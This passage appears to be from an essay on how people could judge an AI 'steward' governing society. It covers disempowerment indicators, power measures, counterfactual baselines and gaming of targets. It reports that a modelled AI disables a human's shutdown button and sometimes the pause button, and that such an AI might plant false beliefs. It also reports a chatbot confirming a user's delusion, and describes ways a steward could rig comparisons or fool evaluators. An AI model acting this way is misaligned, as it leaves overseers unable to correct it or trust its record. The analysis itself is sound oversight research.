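*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The economy could still grow quickly, so rising incomes might hide the loss.

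The paper proposes several indicators to detect this:

- **Economic:** the share of national income going to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much AI spends without supervision.
- **Cultural:** the share of widely consumed content that humans mainly create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how well AI systems can sway emotions or invent ideologies.
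- **Political:** how complex legislation is, what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security services, and how far democratic procedures still affect results.

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how influence in one area turns into influence in another, for example through AI-assisted lobbying. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and where the tipping points are.

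These indicators would be most useful before a steward took over. Once a steward had lasting authority over most decisions, many of the indicators would be near their worst values whether it was good or bad, and only the effect of democratic procedures would be much help in judging whether people could still overrule it. Some indicators are also easy to misread. For example, complex laws are a sign that people cannot follow what governs them, but a simple law could leave every decision to the steward.

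Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest movements and political conflict. People have often resisted new technologies, which gives his objection some support. But they can resist only if they notice the change and are able to organise, so his objection is a reason to measure both abilities rather than assume they will last.

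### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* studied a smaller kind of disempowerment, in conversations between individuals and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Since a transcript seldom shows someone's true values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

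The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They had AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a typical case, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values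 in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Low rates can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations. The rates for actual harm are probably underestimates, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and many people who regret taking advice never return to say so. The figures also rely on imperfect ratings and cover only one company's product, so rates for other chatbots may differ. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate had changed.

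The same ratings give a reason to distrust approval as a measure of how well an AI serves people. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, and most of the users with false beliefs expressed no regret. People who don't know that a steward has misled them may therefore rate it well instead of complaining.

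## Measuring the options people still have

People may approve of a steward because they have been misled, so researchers might prefer a measure that does not depend on opinion. One candidate is an option measure, which quantifies how many different futures people could still bring about, whether or not they want them.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She might become an engineer whether she had a wide range of jobs open to her or no alternative. An option measure should distinguish these two cases, just as it should distinguish Sen's fasting people from his starving people.

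### Counting the options

The simplest measure is a count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered how to rank menus, meaning sets of options from which a person can pick one. They made three assumptions:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same amount of freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
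3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that any consistent ranking that meets all three assumptions must rank menus only by how many options they contain. For example, a person might walk, cycle or take the bus to work. The first assumption makes being able only to walk equal to being able only to take the bus. The third assumption keeps the two menus equal when cycling is added to both. Repeating this shows that all menus of two are equal. The second assumption ranks having both walking and the bus above having walking alone. The third keeps that order when cycling is added to both, so a menu of three ranks above a menu of two. The same steps work for menus of any size.

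Counting options leads to absurd results because it gives every option equal weight. A steward could forbid emigration and make up for it by adding one new flavour of toothpaste. The option of working unpaid down a mine would add as much freedom as a university place. An optimizer scored on the count would fill people's lives with trivial choices, because those are the easiest to create. Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", so the theorem is best read as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions.

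Foster weakens the assumptions to find which one is responsible for the result. If the second assumption says only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the only new ranking this allows is one that treats all menus as equal. If the third also stops applying to the removal of options, it becomes possible to count options up to a limit and ignore the rest, so that with a limit of five, six options rank the same as sixty. A limit would give the steward less reason to invent toothpaste flavours, but the ranking would still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that the first assumption is mainly responsible.

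Sen attacked the same assumption, that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. He argued that someone who can only hop home on one leg has less freedom than someone who can only walk home normally. Jones and Sugden found a related contradiction between three judgements that each seem true: being able to walk or hop is better than being able only to hop, it is no better than being able only to walk, and the two single-option menus are equal. At least one must be false, and the last is the easiest to give up.

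### Allowing for similarity and value

One way to improve the count is to group similar options first. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a rule that the same two economists published in 2000. The rule divides a menu into the fewest groups in which all the options are similar to one another, then counts the groups. Fifty similar toothpastes then count as one option. But someone has to decide which options are similar, and a steward that classed all newspapers as similar could close all but one of them without lowering the score.

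Ryan also describes an approach by Klemisch-Ahlert that treats options as points in space and considers how far they spread. One of its assumptions is that a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region enclosed by the existing ones. This deals with padding but overvalues extremes. If jobs differ only in their hours, someone who can work 5 or 80 hours a week gains no freedom, under this assumption, from the offer of a 40-hour job.

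Other economists take into account how good the options are. The most direct method is to judge a menu by the option the person likes best. This gives the right answer for walking and hopping, but it also implies that Jill loses nothing if every career except engineering disappears. A steward that could predict everyone's choices could remove all the alternatives without the measure showing any loss.

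Foster proposes a compromise for people who are unsure what they will want. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every preference the person might turn out to have. If Jill might come to prefer teaching, a menu of teaching and engineering offers her more freedom than engineering alone. Adding unpaid work in a mine gives her no more freedom if nothing could make her want to do it. Many menus cannot be compared in this way, such as teaching alone and engineering alone when Jill might prefer either.

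The answer also depends on which preferences researchers include. Including only Jill's present preference means judging a menu by its best option again. If they include every conceivable preference, even the mine is somebody's favourite, so Foster's numerical version of the measure goes back to simply counting the options.

The choice of which preferences to include matters under a steward because the steward can influence what people want. Suppose it raised a generation who never thought of leaving the country. If researchers included only the preferences people actually had, closing the border would not reduce their measured options. Jones and Sugden would instead include any preference that a reasonable person in that position might have. This protects people better, as long as the steward does not decide who is reasonable.

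### Three measures from AI research

AI researchers wanted something a machine could calculate without knowing what people value. Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of the world. Engineers use channel capacity for the amount of information that can pass through a noisy telephone line. Here the action is the message sent and the later state is the message received:

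empowerment = the largest possible value of (uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the action is known)

The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, and it is measured in bits. Four buttons that reliably open four different rooms give 2 bits, because 2² = 4. Duplicate actions add nothing, so a fifth button that opens one of the same rooms leaves empowerment at 2 bits. Unreliable actions count for less. A switch that does what you want 90% of the time, and the opposite otherwise, gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1, and one that works half the time gives none.

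Two later measures come from research on preventing an AI from doing damage as a side effect of its task. Relative reachability (Krakovna et al., 2018) penalises the AI for making possible states of the world harder for it to reach than they would be under some baseline, such as the AI doing nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the AI can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation (Turner et al., 2020) gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises actions that increase or decrease how well it could pursue them. Penalising increases discourages the AI from acquiring power.

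| Measure | What it counts | Whose options |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Later states that actions can reliably distinguish | Whichever agent's actions researchers put in; some later work uses a human's |
| Relative reachability | States that remain reachable | The AI's |
| Attainable utility preservation | How well it could pursue a set of goals | The AI's |

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation take the AI's perspective. This is a serious limitation for a steward. Suppose it locks the gates of a city and keeps the key. The people inside lose a great deal, but the steward can still bring about almost any state that it could before, including one in which everybody has left, so relative reachability may register hardly any loss. Attainable utility preservation might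 not help either, because a steward that could already lock the gates gains little power by doing it.

Empowerment can measure people's own options, but it counts them regardless of people's goals, so a person who could produce a thousand different patterns of dust would score highly. The measure also assumes that people use their actions perfectly, and it includes no method for combining different people's scores.

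### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Potham, an independent researcher, try to fix these faults. They define a person's power by how many possible goals the person could attain, and how reliably. The AI needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the world works and a model of what people would do if they had each goal, but it does not try to learn what anyone actually wants.

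A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Jill is an engineer. For each goal, the AI calculates a number C between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the expected value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, an 80% chance of attaining a goal in exactly ten steps gives C = 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. The person's power, in bits, is then

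I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham require it to be above 1 and suggest 2, which squares each chance.

| What the person can attain | Sum of C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, each for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any of eight goals, each with a 50% chance | 2 | 1 bit |
| One goal for certain and no others | 1 | 0 bits |
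| Four goals, one of which comes about at random whatever the person does | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The last row is part of their case for choosing 2. Someone who fully controls which of four outcomes happens has 2 bits of power, so it seems natural that someone whose outcome is decided entirely by chance should have minus 2. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated parts of life. If Jill can choose any of four careers and any of eight towns, she has 2 bits from careers and 3 from towns, which add up to 5 bits for the 32 combinations.

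Adding options can reduce a person's power on this measure, because people make mistakes. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and the person is more likely to pick the right option than any other single one, but not certain to. With the model's rationality parameter set to 3, which looks plausible, five options give the person an 83% chance of getting what they want and 1.8 bits of power. Power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options, where the chance is 53%. With 100 options, the chance falls to 17% and power to 1.5 bits. An optimizer scored on this measure, unlike one scored on the number of options, would therefore stop adding options at some point.

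### Protecting a person's last choice

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to those with little power:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The term 2^(−ξI) measures how disempowered someone is. It is 1 for a person with 0 bits of power and approaches zero as power grows. The positive parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the score falls to about −0.09, although the total is the same.

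The formula can rule out some trade-offs altogether. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit, enough to choose between two certain goals. Each contributes 2^(−ξ), so the sum is

(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ)

Now the steward takes away the first person's choice, leaving 0 bits, and makes the others more powerful. The first person's term becomes 1. However powerful the others become, their terms stay above zero, so the new sum is more than 1. A larger sum means a lower P. The change therefore makes things worse whenever the old sum was 1 or less:

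(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1, which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 3, no gain to seven others can make up for one person's loss of their last bit. This protection is stronger than that of the prioritarian formulas for lifespans, where enough small benefits could always outweigh an early death, but it holds only up to a certain number of people. With ξ = 1, it protects a person against gains to only one other. If one person loses their last bit while two others each go from 1 bit to 3, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the change counts as an improvement.

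Protecting each person against gains to all eight billion others would require ξ to be about 33. The formula would then behave much like leximin and could require everyone else to give up too much. The guarantee also assumes that the others start with 1 bit each. If someone else starts with no choice, the steward can take away the first person's choice and offset the loss by giving a choice to the one who had none. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it as a way of giving everyone a minimum of individual rights.

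### How an AI would pursue human power

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI pursue people's combined power over time, with penalties for unevenness and uncertainty. It would do this "softly", choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always. They recommend this because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power, which an AI that always maximized the score might sacrifice.

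In one of several small imagined cases, a person orders such an AI to do A or B but has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. If the AI obeys at once, the discounted chance of the person getting what they want is about 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers differ, the figure rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers the figure slightly, because the extra step takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake. The AI would therefore ask once. If an action is irreversible, asking also gives the person more time to change their mind.

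The AI would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to people. Someone who knows what to expect from the AI can plan around it, and so can attain more goals. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who believes the commitment.

In another, less comfortable case, one person has a pause button and a button that destroys the AI, and the AI can disable either. In the model, being able to pause the AI adds 1 bit to the person's power, and being able to destroy it adds another. In a simulation, the person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI left the pause button working if it expected the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. It disabled the destroy button unless it expected that the person was very unlikely to use it.

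This is because the measure treats the ability to get rid of the AI as one more option, worth 1 bit, while destroying the AI permanently removes 10 bits. This is partly sensible, since nobody should be able to switch off a hospital's life support in a moment of anger. But people might need to replace a steward because it was wrong about how much power they had. The AI also has more reason to disable even the pause button as the gap between 100 and 90 widens, which could happen because the AI becomes more helpful or because people forget how to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume there is a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep them less dependent.

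They also describe behaviour that they expect but have not proved. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose villagers share a well that will run dry unless most save water, and each will save only if the others do. If they rightly doubt that the others are saving, the AI could increase everyone's power by telling each of them that the rest are. Penalising the gap between what people believe and what the AI's model predicts might discourage this. The AI might also gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

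Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured, but this defence depends on the measure being right.

### The AI's model behind the number

In this proposal, every C comes from the AI's own model. If the model wrongly predicts that anyone who applies to leave the country will succeed, the AI will count leaving as an option for people who cannot leave. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lists of goals.

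The toothpaste problem recurs with the list of goals. Suppose a person can certainly live in the capital or leave the country, and the list has no other goals. The person's power is 1 bit, and closing the border reduces it to 0. But if someone splits "live in the capital" into twenty goals, one for each district, closing the border only reduces the person's power from 4.39 bits to 4.32. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion in an appendix and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. The result would still depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

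The AI's model of people may not be a neutral description either. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had the AI assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. They chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments and said they were not aiming for realism.

When the AI estimates how likely people are to attain their goals, it includes its own intended behavior. If it could lock the gates tomorrow but doesn't intend to, people's ability to leave still counts in full. The measure is therefore closer to freedom as non-interference than to Pettit's freedom as non-domination, and the subjects of a kind master could score very well on it.

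So far the evidence for this approach is mathematical. The worked cases involve one person and a handful of actions, which is far simpler than governing a country. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

Using the measure to judge a steward, rather than as the steward's own objective, would require a model that the steward did not build. Evaluators could check parts of that model by trial. An outside body could draw goals, such as changing jobs, moving to another town or starting a newspaper, from a list the steward had not seen, and ask randomly chosen people to pursue them. If the model gave 20 such goals a 90% chance each, the measure would come to about 4 bits. If only 40% of attempts succeeded, the figure should be nearer 1.7. The volunteers would have to keep their role secret, because a steward that recognised them could make their goals easier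 to reach. Nobody could try some of the most important goals, such as shutting the steward down for good, just to see whether they were possible.

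## What would have happened without the steward

World life expectancy rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019. No AI steward existed, but one that took over in 2000 and did nothing could have cited the same rise as evidence that it served humanity well. Good figures support that conclusion only if the steward caused them. Neither a high level nor an upward trend shows this by itself, because a steward can inherit both.

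People who want to judge a steward need a counterfactual baseline, the value an indicator would have had without the steward. The steward's effect on the indicator is the actual value minus the baseline. Nobody can observe the baseline, so the estimated effect depends on how people estimate it.

### Longer lives at the same income

In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting Preston curve is steep among poor countries and nearly flat among rich ones. He also found that the whole curve had moved up between the 1930s and the 1960s, so people lived longer in the 1960s than people in countries with the same real income had in the 1930s. Preston attributed most of the gain in life expectancy to medical and public health knowledge that had spread between countries, and only 10–25% to rising incomes. *Health, Income,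 and the Preston Curve* confirms the upward shift with 150 years of data and credits both economic growth and medical knowledge. Better schooling is a rival explanation for part of the pattern.

The curve gives a rough baseline for a single country. Suppose life expectancy in a steward's country rises from 68 to 73 over twenty years while income stays at $10,000 per person. If life expectancy in other countries with that income rose from 68 to 72, the steward can claim credit for at most one of the five years. If the steward had also doubled incomes, and countries with $20,000 per person now had a life expectancy of 75, then 73 would look poor, because the steward would have made people richer without the usual gain in health.

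This comparison works only if the new knowledge comes from somewhere other than the steward. A steward that invented a malaria vaccine and gave it to every country would raise the curve, and the comparison would not count the gain as the steward's.

### Rulers who died in office

Economists have faced the same problem in judging human rulers. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is misleading, because a bad economy can cause the change. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths does not depend on the economy. It covers the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 for which there was enough data. It excludes assassinations because political or economic trouble might have provoked them.

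For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They then checked whether the change was larger than the ups and downs that the country usually had. If leaders made no difference, the years around a death would look like any others. In fact, the changes had a variance about 31% higher than normal. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points a year, so the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average comes to roughly

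√(0.31 × 0.06² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

This assumes that each leader's quality is unrelated to the next leader's. When Jones and Olken pretended the leaders had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

The average change in growth was almost zero, because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. Under Mao Zedong, China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year in the years with data, compared with 5.9% afterwards. Leaders' effect on growth was larger in autocracies, at about 2.1 percentage points, and largest where no party or legislature limited the leader. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. A steward that nobody could restrain would resemble an autocrat, so its quality could make outcomes much better or much worse.

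Jones and Olken's method would be hard to use on an AI steward because it relies on leaders dying in office. An AI does not die of natural causes, and its replacement might be an updated version with much the same policies. Jones and Olken point out that their tests can miss the influence of leaders who resemble their successors. A steward that chose its own successor might therefore appear to have had no effect, even if it had greatly changed people's lives.

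### Building a second Venezuela

Evidence that rulers matter in general does not show whether a particular ruler deserves the credit that admirers give them. *Leader Value Added* notes that fast growth helps justify the rule of Deng Xiaoping in China, Augusto Pinochet in Chile, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda.

Grier and Maynard, in *The economic consequences of Hugo Chavez*, examined a single ruler with the synthetic control method, which Bollyky and colleagues also used to study democracy and health. Chávez governed Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013. Absher, Grier and Grier (2018), in *The Economic & Social Consequences of Left-Populist Regimes in Latin America*, extended the study to three more countries, and their estimate for infant mortality in Venezuela shows how the method works:

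1. The researchers choose a pool of "donor" countries that resemble Venezuela but did not have the kind of government they are studying. Absher and colleagues drew on 24 countries in the Americas or with large energy exports.
2. A computer finds the weights that make the donors' average match Venezuela as closely as possible before 1999. Here they were 40% Panama, 30% Paraguay, 18% Kuwait and 12% Norway.
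3. The researchers keep these weights and calculate the same average for each later year. If the four countries had 15, 20, 8 and 3 infant deaths per 1,000 births (invented figures), the synthetic Venezuela would have 0.40 × 15 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.18 × 8 + 0.12 × 3 = 13.8.
4. They subtract this from the real figure. If the real Venezuela had 13, they would credit the government with preventing 0.8 deaths per 1,000 births.
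5. They repeat the exercise for every donor, as though Chávez had come to power there too. If only one of 24 donors shows a larger gap than Venezuela, after they allow for how well each control fitted beforehand, the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

Poverty, health and inequality all improved under Chávez. Grier and Maynard did not credit his government with these gains, because the same indicators also improved in the synthetic Venezuelas they used as controls. Income per person ended almost a third below the control. Life expectancy, if anything, rose more slowly than in the control, though inequality may have fallen faster after 2003 (Grier and Maynard, quoted in a 2016 post on Stalin, Chávez and Castro on the blog Nintil).

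Absher and colleagues used newer data and somewhat different donors. They found a similar loss of income, but also a small improvement in infant mortality. The improvement was often statistically significant between 2000 and 2009, but not afterwards. The evidence that incomes suffered under Chávez is therefore stronger than the evidence that he did nothing for health.

The method can reverse a ranking. Of the four countries in the later study, Bolivia grew fastest under its new government but did worst compared with its control, ending almost 40% poorer than the control. Unfavorable results are not limited to left-wing governments. Escalante applied the method to Chile and found that income fell well short of the control for at least the first fifteen years after Pinochet's coup.

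These estimates depend on how closely the imitation country matches the real one. The control for Venezuela's income was 44% Nigeria, 21% Norway, 17% El Salvador and 15% Peru, with a little Saudi Arabia, and it typically missed Venezuela's actual income before 1999 by $937 per person. The gap after 1999 also includes the effects of everything else that happened only in Venezuela. Opponents of Chávez shut down much of the oil industry in a strike in 2002–03, and the method cannot separate the damage they did from his. *Synthetic Control*, a set of teaching notes, warns that researchers who pick convenient donors can produce almost any fit, and advises them to choose the pool of possible donors in advance by a clear rule. An AI steward could try millions of pools and publish the one that made its record look best.

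### When there is only one world

If a steward governs every country, no countries are left to serve as donors, so researchers cannot calculate a weighted average of countries without the steward or run the placebo test on them. They also cannot rerun history. There are nearly two hundred countries, and Absher and colleagues still say that nobody will get a good randomised trial of political systems in the foreseeable future.

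Even if the steward governed only half the world, comparing that half with the other would be unreliable. If the steward invented a vaccine that added three years to people's lives and shared it, both halves would gain three years and the measured effect would be zero. If it hired away the other half's doctors and shortened lives there by a year, the measured effect would be a one-year gain for the steward's half. Economists call such effects spillovers. They would be large for a system that made most of the world's discoveries or controlled most of its trade.

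People could still get some evidence by planning ahead, for example by introducing the steward region by region in an order decided by lottery. If four of 40 regions join each year, the regions still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have joined. This comparison can estimate the effect of a few extra years of the steward, but not of thirty years, because no regions are left waiting after the tenth year. The steward could bias the result by spending heavily on the first regions or by neglecting services that waiting regions also rely on, such as the electricity supply. Waiting regions might also put off building hospitals that they expect the steward to build.

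Researchers could instead randomise tasks. A computer outside the steward's control would assign each planning application or hospital rota to either the steward or human staff. With thousands of tasks, researchers could estimate quite precisely who does them better, and they could keep doing so while the steward was in power. But a steward that recognised the trial could work harder on its own tasks or give the human staff worse information. Because the trial measures performance on separate tasks, it also would not show the effect of one system having authority over all of them, even if the steward did each one better than people do.

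Sealed forecasts need no comparison group. Before the steward takes over, independent forecasters would write down what they expect each indicator to be in later years under human government, and lock the forecasts away. This is the only one of these methods that works for a steward that takes over everywhere at once. Its weakness is that forecasters miss important events. Because of covid-19, a steward that took over in 2019 would soon have done much worse than almost any forecast made that year. Forecasters could partly correct for this by stating how their figures should change if there is a pandemic or a major war. They should also give ranges wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. If they expect a life expectancy of 76 in twenty years, with a 90% chance that it will be between 72 and 80, a result of 79 is not much evidence that the steward did better than human government would have.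 A future steward that was already advising the forecasters could also make them too pessimistic, so that its own results would later look better.

A few regions could keep human rule permanently. They would provide the only long-term comparison and ensure that some people still know how to govern without the steward. Statistically, they would be weak evidence. If one of twenty regions kept human rule and this made no difference to its people, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of coming last. Regions that volunteered might also differ from the rest, so a lottery should choose which volunteers keep human rule. The steward could make human rule look bad by charging these regions more for medicine or attracting their best engineers. If the steward were better, people in these regions would be worse off for the sake of the comparison, which is a reason to let them leave or change their minds.

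### Four worlds to compare with

Even a perfect estimate covers only the comparison that people choose to make. *FiveThirtyEight Gets it Wrong on Venezuela*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, quotes an article that said Venezuelans who supported Chávez compared the country with its own past, while his opponents compared it with the rest of Latin America. CEPR calls the article's thesis strange but agrees that Chávez looks better against the past. Many rulers would have looked good by that comparison. According to an article in LASA Forum, income per person fell by 22% between 1978 and 1998, poverty rose from 23% to 57%, and oil prices were at historic lows just before Chávez took office.

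A steward's results can be compared with those of at least four possible worlds. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the life expectancy of 81 after twenty years under the steward.

| Comparison world | Life expectancy there | Steward's apparent effect | What the comparison helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before the steward | 73 | +8 years | Whether people live longer than they used to |
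| The same twenty years with no AI | 77 | +4 years | Whether the steward is better than having no AI |
| Human government using the same AI as a tool | 84 | −3 years | Whether an AI should have lasting authority |
| A different steward | 79 | +2 years | Which steward to have |

Life expectancy rose from 73 to 81 years under the steward, which looks excellent compared with the past but poor compared with what people would have achieved using the same AI. Ordinary progress would have raised it to 77, and using the AI as a tool would have raised it to 84, so giving the AI authority lowered it by three years. This could happen if the AI discovered the same drugs either way, but elected governments would have spent more than the steward did on getting them to patients.

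The steward's defenders could object that people might also use a powerful AI to fight a war. If human government had a 10% chance of a disaster that cut life expectancy to 40, its expected figure would be 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 40 = 79.6, and the steward's 81 would be better. This is a serious argument for a steward, but it compares human government's expected figure with the steward's actual one. The steward may also have risked a disaster and avoided it by luck. If that risk was 5%, its expected figure would be 0.95 × 81 + 0.05 × 40, or about 79.0, and human government would be slightly ahead again. Twenty good years under the steward would not settle which of these risks was larger.

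Only the third comparison bears on whether the steward should have its authority, and the steward can easily prevent people from making it. Regions that keep human rule could provide it, but only if their officials had the same AI. If the steward gave them an older version, or none, their results would be closer to those of a world with no AI, and the steward would appear to gain four years instead of losing three. A comparison with a different steward can be rigged in a similar way, by choosing a rival bad enough to make almost any system look good.

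### Baselines as incentives

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects also have to choose a baseline. Their work shows what can happen when a system acts on the comparison instead of merely being judged by it. A typical method subtracts a penalty from the system's reward:

reward for the task − β × distance between the present state and the baseline state

The number β sets how much side effects matter. Relative reachability is one way to measure the distance from the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in small simulated grid worlds.

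The starting-state baseline, which is the world as it was when the system began, gives the system a reason to interfere with changes that people make. In one test, the system's task was to reach a particular square while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, the system took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, even though this didn't help the system reach the square any sooner. A steward penalised for every change to the world it inherited might similarly stop people from founding towns or changing their religion.

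The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing from the beginning. With this baseline, the system isn't penalized when people eat their sushi. But it has a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior researchers call offsetting. In another test, the system was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase broke in the baseline. By the same reasoning, a steward that saved a million people from an epidemic would move closer to its baseline if they died of something else.

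*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that whether offsetting is desirable depends on the case. A steward that opens a dam for repairs ought to close it afterwards, but the baseline does not distinguish closing the dam from killing the survivors. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that a system which has already had a large effect may try to reverse it regardless of the harm this causes. A steward that built a city thirty years ago might try to remove it, because the baseline contains no city.

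The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing at its latest step. Once the vase is safe, it is safe in the baseline too, so the system gains nothing by putting it back. In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If a system places a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step, and when the vase later falls, it falls in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by comparing the predicted futures after acting and after doing nothing. With that correction, a system penalized using relative reachability avoided both stealing the sushi and breaking the vase.

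They also describe a remaining fault. If a system is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee over the passenger then incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. A steward that runs the power grid and the hospitals is always in that position. If it did nothing tomorrow, thousands of people might die, so almost any harm it did to them today would look small by comparison. As people came to depend on it more, the baseline would get worse, which would make the steward's record look better.

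Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but say that such a default is hard to define for every task. For a steward, the default could be an orderly handover to human staff. Exercises in which people run a city's services without AI would help estimate how well the handover would go.

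## How human institutions have met their targets and missed the point

The argument from good figures assumes that indicators still show how well the steward serves humanity once people judge it on them. Nobody can test this directly because no such steward exists. But governments have set numerical targets for factories, farms, hospitals and police forces for about a century, and researchers have recorded how the people subject to those targets responded.

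### Five ways to game a target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses "gaming" to mean behaviour that meets a target while defeating its purpose, or that lets work get worse where no target applies. Gaming takes at least five forms.

People can shift their effort to whatever the target counts. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Economists have built formal models of when a target will cause such a shift.

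When a target sets a threshold, results tend to bunch just inside it. English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and a study of how long patients stayed found a peak at four hours. Under such a target, a hospital gets no extra credit for treating someone in one hour instead of three, and none for helping a patient who has already waited five.

Institutions can also meet targets by choosing easy cases. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that hospitals and surgeons had selected healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Surgeons in England have the same incentive, though the evidence there is anecdotal. About 2% of patients die, so a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, and a third death would raise her rate by half.

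People may also hold back when planners base next year's target on this year's results, because doing very well earns them a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and researchers found it in English health care cost targets in the 1990s. Giving every hospital the same fixed target avoids this effect, but the best hospitals can then let their results slip towards the target.

Finally, people can report results that never happened. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses fell unevenly as response times got longer. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes.

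### Soviet quotas and hidden reserves

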